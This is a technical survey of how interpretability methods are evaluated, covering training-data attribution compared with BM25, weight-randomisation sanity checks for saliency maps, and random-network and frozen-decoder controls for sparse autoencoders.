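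The studies also measure agreement in different parts of the list. An overlap of 11 documents in the top 100 would add only about 0.0003 to Spearman's correlation over 100,000 documents, so both results could be true of the same pair of rankings. This can't be the whole explanation, because Schoenegger and Roth also found low agreement when they used rank-biased overlap. But their collections were small. The top 0.1% of a collection is 100 documents if it has 100,000, but only one if it has 1,000. Most of the documents they ranked must have little connection to the query, and there is no reason to expect two methods to put those in the same order.

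How negative scores are ranked may also affect agreement with BM25. Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the absolute size of their influence, while Schoenegger and Roth put the most helpful documents first and the most harmful last. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, and a training document says the capital is Sydney. The document shares many words with the query and probably makes the correct answer less likely. It would raise agreement with BM25 under the absolute ranking and lower it under the ranking that puts harmful documents last.

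Schoenegger and Roth also use the name BM25 for a measure that differs from the usual search score. They describe each document by its BM25 scores against every document in the collection, then compare these lists of scores. Two documents with no words in common can score highly if both resemble the same other documents. Long documents may also score highly for almost any query, because BM25 adds up a contribution from every query word. Low agreement with this measure doesn't imply low agreement with ordinary BM25.

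Finally, the training data differ. Shared words often indicate a shared topic in web text, but in instruction data they may come only from the repeated prompt templates mentioned earlier. The training stage differs too, since one study measured the influence of pretraining text and the other measured the influence of fine-tuning examples. Separating these explanations would require changing one factor at a time, for instance by running EK-FAC and ordinary BM25 on the fine-tuned models with a much larger collection.

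### Why agreement can't identify the better ranking

The 89 documents outside BM25's top 100 could be causes that share few words with the query, or they could be errors, and the overlap can't distinguish the two. The 11 shared documents may not be causes either, because a document can match the query's wording and have a high estimated influence without having shaped the answer. A random sample of 100,000 web documents probably doesn't include the ones that mattered most for a given answer.

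Retraining gives some evidence about which ranking is right. For the stated facts, Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten examples chosen by BM25 or by LESS, a version of gradient cosine similarity that also accounts for how the training algorithm rescales gradients, and then retrained the models. For the model with 8 billion parameters, BM25's top 50 had contained 86.6% of the supporting sentences and LESS's only 3.6%. Yet removing LESS's choices had the larger effect. The retrained model answered 29.3% of the questions correctly without them, compared with 39.3% without BM25's choices. The order was the same for the two smaller models. The researchers give no figure for removing random examples, so removing LESS's choices may have partly damaged the model in general instead of removing the particular facts.

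The planted facts show that two methods can score nearly the same at finding altered examples, yet removing the examples they rank highest can affect the model very differently. In the 8-billion-parameter model, embeddings from the model itself found 62.5% of the altered examples and gradient cosine similarity found 62.6%. For each method, the researchers removed its top ten examples for every altered entity and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the planted mistakes on 20.2% of the questions when the embeddings had chosen the removed examples, and on 1.0% when gradient similarity had chosen them.

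## Randomising the network behind a saliency map

A tester can also change the model and see whether the explanation changes with it. If a heatmap looks the same after all the learned weights are replaced with random numbers, what it shows can't come from learning. This check doesn't require a list of true causes, and it takes little computation because the network doesn't have to be retrained. Adebayo and colleagues made it the best-known test of saliency maps in 2018, and other researchers have since found several ways in which it gives the wrong result.

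### Resetting the weights

The main version of the test works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random numbers, of the kind used to start training, and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until the whole network is random.
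4. Compare each new map with the original.

In another version, the tester resets a single layer and leaves all the others trained, which shows which layers the map depends on.

Adebayo and colleagues applied both versions to Inception v3, a large convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and reset its weights in 17 blocks. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). It made no difference whether they drew the random weights from a bell-shaped or a uniform distribution.

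They measured similarity in four ways:

- Spearman's correlation between the pixel scores of the two maps.
- The same correlation after dropping the minus signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- The correlation between two summaries of the directions in which edges run in each part of the map.

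To see what a low value looks like, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 photographs. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

The methods included Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer. It weights each filter's output by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that output, adds up the results and discards negative values. The map is coarse, so some users multiply it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation map to get guided Grad-CAM.

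The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods pass the test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM hardly changed on any network, whichever layers were random. This is expected from the algebra, because guided backpropagation approximately recovers the image even when the filters are random.

The measures didn't always agree. By SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Two coarse, smooth maps probably match over large areas even when they highlight different regions. Grad-CAM therefore passes only if we give more weight to the other evidence.

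### Same picture, different signs

On Inception v3, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomised. Their correlation with the original maps also stayed high when signs were ignored, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Five pixels are enough to reproduce this. Suppose that resetting the network changes only the signs of some gradients.

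| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient, trained network | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient, random network | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, trained | 1 | −2 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Gradient × input, random | 1 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 5 |

The last two rows have a Spearman's correlation of exactly 0, but removing the signs makes them identical, with a correlation of 1. This is because the network determines the signs, while the sizes come from the picture.

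Sundararajan and Taly argued in 2018, in reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo and three colleagues, that integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) repeat this point in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and object that the original tests dropped the signs. The main 2018 paper reports correlations both with and without the signs, and its warning concerns what people see. The signs carry information about the network, since they show which pixels count for the class and which count against it, but someone looking at a map in shades of grey sees only the size of each pixel's attribution.

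### Training on shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether maps depend on the link between images and labels. They shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained the small networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training examples. The networks could reach this accuracy only by memorising the examples, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

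The gradient map changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM map broke up into disconnected patches. The guided backpropagation map also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so it would look plausible to anyone who didn't know about the labels. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the shape of the digit, but the signs of their scores changed.

A network that memorises labels still has to tell the pictures apart, so it may well learn some of the same strokes and outlines as a properly trained one. If it does, the two networks' maps should be somewhat similar. The test is most informative about claims that a map shows why a picture has a particular label, because the memorising network has learned no general rule for assigning labels.

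### The edge detector as a control

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to measure the resemblance to an edge detector described in the introduction. The maps closest to the edge detector's output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps were also the least affected by randomisation. When they blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and computed the maps again, those from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM looked much as they had for the full photograph.

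The resemblance alone could mean that the network classifies by outlines. That explanation becomes less likely when a random network, which can't classify anything, gives nearly the same map. But random convolutional layers respond to edges, so the map may still describe something about the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues accept this and say that such a method is suitable only where knowing the architecture is enough.

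### When the task decides the result

An MNIST picture contains only a digit on a black background. A correct map for a trained network marks the digit, and a random network also has nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps for the two networks are therefore weak evidence about the method on MNIST. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, because most show a single object near the centre.

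They designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would differ from a random network's:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each was right 99% of the time.
- They put two small photographs side by side, one from a group of classes such as espresso and banana and the other from a group such as baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%.

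Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all of these tasks. For a picture of an espresso beside a baboon, the fine-tuned network's map marked only the espresso. The maps from a random network and from a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet classes marked both halves.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, from examples, but one clear case in which the map depends on training is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. This agrees with the finding by Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers determine which parts of the picture remain in the map.

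The result doesn't show that guided backpropagation can explain a choice between classes. In the paired task, the network learned to ignore baboons altogether, so even a map showing only what the convolutional layers respond to would leave the baboon out. A harder test would be to train the network to recognise both objects and then produce a separate map for each. Nie and colleagues' comparison of maps for different classes suggests that guided backpropagation would do badly.

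### What random top layers leave in place

Randomising layers from the output down leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test. If those layers don't respond to an area of still water, the layers above can't either. A faithful map should give the water a score near zero whether the upper layers are trained or random. Binder and colleagues demonstrated this with LRP on VGG-16, using random weights above layer 12. Across five random draws of those weights, the maps still marked the outlines of a fish and a golf ball and left the lake and the grass unmarked.

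Strongly active units also tend to keep their importance. Suppose a unit with random weights receives input from a strong group of units and from an equally large weak group that is a tenth as active. Binder and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two contributions follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's is at least as large only about 3% of the time. With a hundred weak units for every strong one, this rises to 25%, so the effect depends on how concentrated the activity is.

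Many networks, including ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues reset one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the class scores remained correlated with the original ones and the map barely changed. The map should have stayed nearly the same, because the network's output had changed little.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared resetting from the top with resetting from the bottom. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first reset in either direction. After a reset from the top, much of the network's internal activity can stay the same even though it can no longer classify. Resetting from the bottom destroys that activity at once, and it changed every method's maps more. Guided backpropagation and an LRP variant had seemed almost unaffected by resetting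 from the top, but this test showed that they clearly depended on the weights.

Even an exact explanation can keep some of its appearance after the network is randomised. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) built an image classifier called the Hindered Transformer. Transformers normally mix information from all parts of the input, but this one keeps the patches of a picture separate and adds up their contributions at the end. Its map shows how much each patch added to the class score, apart from some constant terms that it divides evenly among the patches.

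Each value in this map is the dot product of a patch's vector with the final layer's weights for the class. Replacing those weights with random ones would make the signs random, but a patch whose vector is ten times as long would still get a value with ten times the magnitude on average. The correlation between the original and randomised maps should therefore fall to about zero, while the correlation between their absolute values could remain well above it. Integrated gradients shows the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that a map is wrong.

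### Why noisy maps do well

A map can also change for reasons unrelated to the weights. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is, apart from a small constant:

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, and σ_AB is their covariance, which is high when the same pixels stand out in both. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, the result is 0.6. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map leaves the covariance at 0.6 on average but raises each variance to 4, so the result falls to 1.2/8 = 0.15. The noisier method seems far more sensitive to the weights, although the underlying maps are as similar as before.

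Binder and colleagues prove that among maps whose covariance isn't negative, pure noise gets the lowest expected SSIM. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are known to behave much like noise, which helps the plain gradient in this test. When the researchers instead blurred the regions each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's confidence, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient methods.

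Several members of this team helped invent LRP, which does poorly under randomisation, so they had a reason to look for faults in the test. But their point about noise is simple algebra and holds regardless of their motives. They don't dispute that a good explanation should depend on the weights. They advise using the test only to decide whether a method responds to randomisation at all, never to rank the methods that do.

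### The choice of measure, in pictures and in text

*Investigating Sanity Checks*, a 2021 paper on images and text by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, shows that the result depends on the similarity measure. It compares integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the input, using ten random draws for each layer. By SSIM, the maps without the multiplication kept only about half as much similarity to their originals as the maps with it. Spearman's correlation showed no such difference, because it fell close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random.

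The same paper tests BERT, an early transformer for text, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attributions changed completely under randomisation, with a median cosine similarity near zero, whether or not the method multiplied by the input. A pixel's brightness is visible in a map, but a token enters BERT as a long list of numbers with no visible pattern. The researchers summed the attributions over each list to get one score per token, and positive and negative values largely cancelled out.

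They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. The evidence for this is weaker than it might seem, because the main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also computed Spearman's correlation for both, and the median was near zero in each case. The experiment does show that the input's structure stays visible in image maps and mostly disappears in token scores. To see how much of a map comes from the multiplication, a tester can follow the paper's advice and draw the map with and without it.

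### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested three detectors trained on everyday scenes. For 15 detections, they randomised a growing share of the weights, starting from the top layers, and looked at how the saliency maps changed. Their score rewards changes such as those in texture and intensity, and subtracts points if the randomised network's map looks like an edge detector's output or shows artefacts.

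| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad, which averages each map over noisy copies of the image, left the scores unchanged. The researchers conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method.

Guided backpropagation scores high on EfficientDet-D0 because this detector has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it gives the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the maps developed a checkerboard pattern as the weights became random. SSIM stayed high because the patterns matched, even though they had shifted across the picture. A tester who looked only at the SSIM scores could have wrongly concluded from this artefact of the architecture that the maps didn't respond to the weights.

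Padmanabhan and colleagues say at one point that Faster R-CNN fails the test and at another that all the methods pass it for detectors. They set no threshold for how much change counts as a pass. They also found that sensitivity to the weights and to the labels differs between object classes, so an average over all classes can hide a failure in one.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues developed two replacements for the original test, which they had first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

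Their smooth test reduces noise before comparing maps. It adds slight random noise to the image 50 times, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps, both for the trained network and for the partly random one. It also resets layers from the bottom up. With less noise, the gradient methods' maps were more similar before and after randomisation, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Binder and colleagues' argument predicts a change in this direction, but noise of this kind explains only a small part of the gap.

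Their efficient test compares only the trained network and a fully random one, and replaces similarity with complexity. It sorts the pixel scores of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low if most scores fall in a few bins and high if they are spread out. If ξ is the entropy, the result is:

(ξ(random map) − ξ(trained map)) / ξ(trained map)

If 90% of the trained network's scores fall in one bin and 10% in another, their entropy is 0.33. If the random network's scores spread evenly over four bins, their entropy is 1.39, a relative increase of about 3.3. The idea is that a random network's output is more disordered, so a faithful map of it should be too.

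This avoids the problem with noise, but a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If the marks moved from the espresso to a baboon of the same size, the map would change completely but the result would still be zero. The test also reversed a well-known verdict by ranking guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

As a control, Hedström and colleagues included a method that returns random numbers, which should rank last. The efficient test consistently ranked it lower than the original test did. In some settings, though, the random method still scored slightly better than Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP.

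They also measured how reliable each test is by checking whether its results are stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. One of the new tests had the highest score in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, but the differences were often within the margin of error. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the efficient test averaged 0.65, the smooth one 0.62 and the original 0.61. The repairs are therefore modest improvements, and none of the three tests is reliable enough to use alone.

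### A protocol for the test

These results suggest the following procedure. Parts of it go beyond what any of the researchers tried.

- Compare the trained network with a fully random one first, because the order of resetting then doesn't matter. Afterwards, reset one layer at a time to find out which layers the map depends on. Keep the image and the class fixed, and check how much the network's output has changed at each step. If it has hardly changed, the map shouldn't change much either.
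- If the map is meant to explain a choice between classes, also ask the trained network for maps of two different classes. A map that stays the same can't explain the choice, even if it changes when the lower layers do.
- Repeat the test with shuffled weights, an option that *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes. Shuffling the trained weights within a layer keeps their sizes and destroys only their arrangement, so a change in the map can't come merely from the random weights being larger or smaller.
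- Report Spearman's correlation with and without signs, together with SSIM. Before computing SSIM, divide each map by the square root of its average squared score, as Hedström and colleagues do. Scaling by the smallest and largest scores lets a few extreme pixels change the result.
- Use at least ten random draws for each setting and a few hundred images, and report the spread as well as the average. Give results for each class if there are enough images.
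- Measure how much the map changes when the network stays trained and the image receives a little noise. If this similarity is already as low as the similarity to the random network's map, the test can't separate sensitivity to the weights from noise.
- Train a second network in the same way from a different random start, if that is affordable, and compute its map too. Count the method as failing if the random network's map is as similar to the original as the second trained network's map is. Set the margin before looking at the results.

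Failing under these conditions is strong evidence against using the method on that network and that kind of image, but passing rules out very little. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method in the comparison passed full randomisation on an artificial dataset, so the test gave no reason to prefer any of them. A useless method can also pass. For example, a program could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and draw the resulting noise as a heatmap. The heatmap would always be the same for a given network but would change completely if the weights changed. The program would therefore pass any version of the test that looks for a drop in similarity, even though its heatmap wouldn't identify the pixels that matter to the network.

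## Random controls for the features sparse autoencoders find

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers, the test that exposed guided backpropagation, also works for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Because an SAE has learned parts of its own, a tester can randomise either the language model, to see whether the SAE's features depend on what the model learned, or part of the SAE, to see whether training the SAE made a difference.

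### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Researchers usually train an SAE on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each token. Let x be one such list. The SAE computes:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active each feature is. The function f sets most of these activities to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activity and adds up the results to rebuild x. There are usually many more features than numbers in x because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time.

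In the original design, training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activities and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, which pushes the SAE towards using few features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly from the first two features, with activities 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with activity 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training pushes the SAE towards the second, even if the model had computed two separate concepts that happened to occur together.

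Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number for each token, BatchTopK keeps a fixed average across many tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs learn general and specific features in nested dictionaries.

### Four ways to score the features

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight of them into a standard test suite. Four matter most here:

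- Explained variance is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. If the variance is 100 and the error is 15, the score is 0.85.
- Automatic interpretability measures how well the description that a language model writes for a feature predicts its activity. A second model, given only the description, judges which of a set of new texts activate the feature.
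- Sparse probing looks for a known concept, such as positive sentiment, in a single feature. It picks the feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then measures how accurately that feature sorts new texts. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Causal editing copies some feature activities from one token to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves it saying that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts survive.

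An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on the last measure, because every other fact would survive.

### Training SAEs on random networks

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with several altered versions:

- One had random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix.
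- Another had the same kind of random weights but kept the trained token embeddings at the input and output.
- A third was the model as it stood before its first training step.
- The last kept all the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A 70-billion-parameter language model described 100 features sampled from each SAE and then scored the descriptions. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the version with noisy embeddings scored close to chance. The trained and random networks often had similar reconstruction scores too. They were easier to tell apart at the smallest model sizes, which fits an earlier result on a one-layer language model, where interpretability scores separated trained from random weights.

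The model before training resembled the trained model less than the other random networks did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. Random weights that match the trained sizes are therefore the better control.

The interpretability score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. When the researchers trained SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions, instead of 64 times as many, on the one-billion-parameter model, explained variance clearly dropped but the interpretability score hardly changed.

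### Structure that was already in the text

Random weights don't destroy the patterns in the input. Suppose each embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so that x = Dz, with most entries of z zero. A random layer without a ReLU multiplies x by a matrix W and gives WDz. The directions are now the columns of WD instead of D, but z is unchanged, so an SAE can find the same sparse pattern in the output. Heap and colleagues also found that random layers with a ReLU can make data sparser, even when the input is noise. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

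The features from random networks mostly respond to single tokens. One feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes. Another, from a network with random weights, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such features are easy to describe and predict, so they can get high interpretability scores. The largest SAE also has room for many of them, since it has 64 times as many features as dimensions, or about 262,000 features, which is roughly five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary.

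To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. A feature that responds only to the token "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 1.39. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

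Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with accurate descriptions. High entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction, because the version with noisy embeddings had the highest entropy. The combination is the most useful measure in the study because it picks out features that respond to many different words for a reason someone can state. It would still miss a feature that depends on context but responds to only one word, such as one for "bank" in texts about rivers.

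### Where trained models come out ahead

The near-tie between trained and random networks may come from a flaw in the score rather than in the features. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison in an appendix to *SAEBench*, on one layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. SAEs trained on the trained model scored only slightly higher on automatic interpretability than those trained on the random one, but they did much better on sparse probing and on a test of removing unwanted correlations.

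The second test starts with a classifier that learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The tester switches off the SAE features most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the professions of both men and women. It improves only if the SAE has separated gender from profession.

Part of the trained model's lead is already present in its activations. A classifier that used the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so the random model's SAE had less information to extract. A fairer comparison is between each SAE and the activations it was trained on. The random model's SAE features did about as well as its raw activations or worse, so the SAE added little.

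The random network did better on one supervised score. This score measures how much accuracy a classifier for one concept loses when the tester removes that concept's features, compared with classifiers for other concepts. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because the classifiers on the random network were less accurate to begin with. The same warning applies to any score that measures change from a model's own starting point.

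Results from chess also suggest that SAEs can find learned structure. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to single input tokens, so an SAE can't find them just by copying the input.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

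Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE. They used three controls:

- The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but each can turn slightly during training, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
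- The frozen encoder has random weights, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used the middle layer of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and SAEs with 73,728 features. The researchers report that the controls match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The table gives each control's averages over three training runs of a BatchTopK SAE.

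| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder comes close to it on probing with one feature, but its editing score is only slightly above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get. Its directions also carry some information about the model, because the researchers drew them to match the covariance of real activations, which favours the directions in which those activations vary most.

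Whether a control is a fair test depends on which part of the SAE the score uses. Interpretability and probing scores use only the features' activations, which the encoder computes. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each feature. Freezing the encoder prevents this, and the resulting SAE does noticeably worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Its probing score was 0.638, about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got on the same layer using single values from the residual stream, without an SAE.

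The frozen-decoder results still undermine the common practice of treating a feature's direction as the model's own representation of the concept in the feature's description. If random directions give features that are nearly as easy to describe, a good description is little evidence that the model uses the direction to represent anything.

Part of the score also comes from the scoring procedure. Probing uses labelled texts to pick the best of 73,728 features, some of which will match a concept by chance. The editing test in *SAEBench* trains a program on 7,000 examples to choose which features to copy, so it can find useful combinations of features that mean little individually.

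Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance in 30 comparisons across two designs, two language models and three layers in all. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing and in 20 for editing. Each SAE was run only three times, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the trained SAE and the control are equal. On the two other layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing, so a tie there reflects the test more than the features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

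### What a soft-frozen decoder can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score in the table but is also the least random of the controls. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees from its starting point. Suppose a feature starts in a random direction r, and the model represents some concept in a perpendicular direction f. Training can move the feature to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a rise to 0.6 would be a large amount of learning.

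Several features together can come closer to f than one alone. If four of them learn the same f from unrelated starting directions, their sum has 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 units along f. Their random parts mostly point different ways, so they add up to a length of 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The cosine similarity of the sum with f is 2.4 / √(2.4² + 1.6²), or 0.83. About 160 features are active for each token in these SAEs, so many such combinations are possible.

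Korznikov and colleagues point out that a random starting direction has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any given concept. A single feature is therefore unlikely to represent the concept exactly, but one feature could still match it partly, or several could match it together. Their results with tighter limits suggest that even small turns away from the starting direction matter. All the rows below start from directions drawn uniformly from the whole space, which is why the last row differs from the frozen decoder in the previous table.

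| Lowest similarity allowed | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees, the limit in the third row, recovers most of the editing score that the frozen decoder loses. A tie between a soft-frozen and a fully trained SAE therefore shows that a high score doesn't require large changes of direction, though learned directions may still be necessary.

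The researchers chose this control because they suggest that SAEs get most of their reconstruction accuracy from small adjustments to random directions. In one run, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, when most directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. If they are right, the soft-frozen decoder resembles an SAE early in training rather than one that has learned nothing.

### Recovering features that the tester created

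Synthetic data allows a direct check because the tester knows which directions an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with the same number of features as there were directions, and counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

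A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input fairly well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also found almost none, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, with about 71% of the variance explained.

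The low percentages are somewhat less damaging because nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. By our calculation from the frequencies in the experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. But an auditor may be looking for rare concepts, and an SAE that misses them would be of little use for finding unusual behaviour.

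Real concepts also tend to occur together, unlike the independent directions in this experiment. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 features active, its average similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

On Gemma's activations, frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage is probably an artefact of the synthetic data. This doesn't follow, because they also argue that scores on real activations can't show whether an SAE has found the true features, so the near-tie is equally compatible with TopK having found many of them.

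### Raw neurons as a rival

A trained dictionary should also do better than the model's own neurons, the hidden units of its multilayer perceptrons. In its early work on SAEs, Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to several unrelated things. Several researchers have recently challenged this claim.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining an output takes about as few neurons as SAE features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in a model with 32 billion parameters have one main job. The estimate depends on how strongly a neuron must respond for the response to count, and on what counts as one job.

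In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in another large model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its specialised sub-networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. Using descriptions of single neurons, a language model could tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, and a description of a neuron that detects a single token would also score well, so neurons need the same random-network control as SAE features.

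These results seem to conflict with *SAEBench*, where SAE features had much higher interpretability scores than neurons. The way researchers describe neurons may explain some of the difference. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the Gospel of John. A description based only on the texts that activate this neuron would list two unrelated topics, and an existing automatic description doesn't mention "John" at all. When Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

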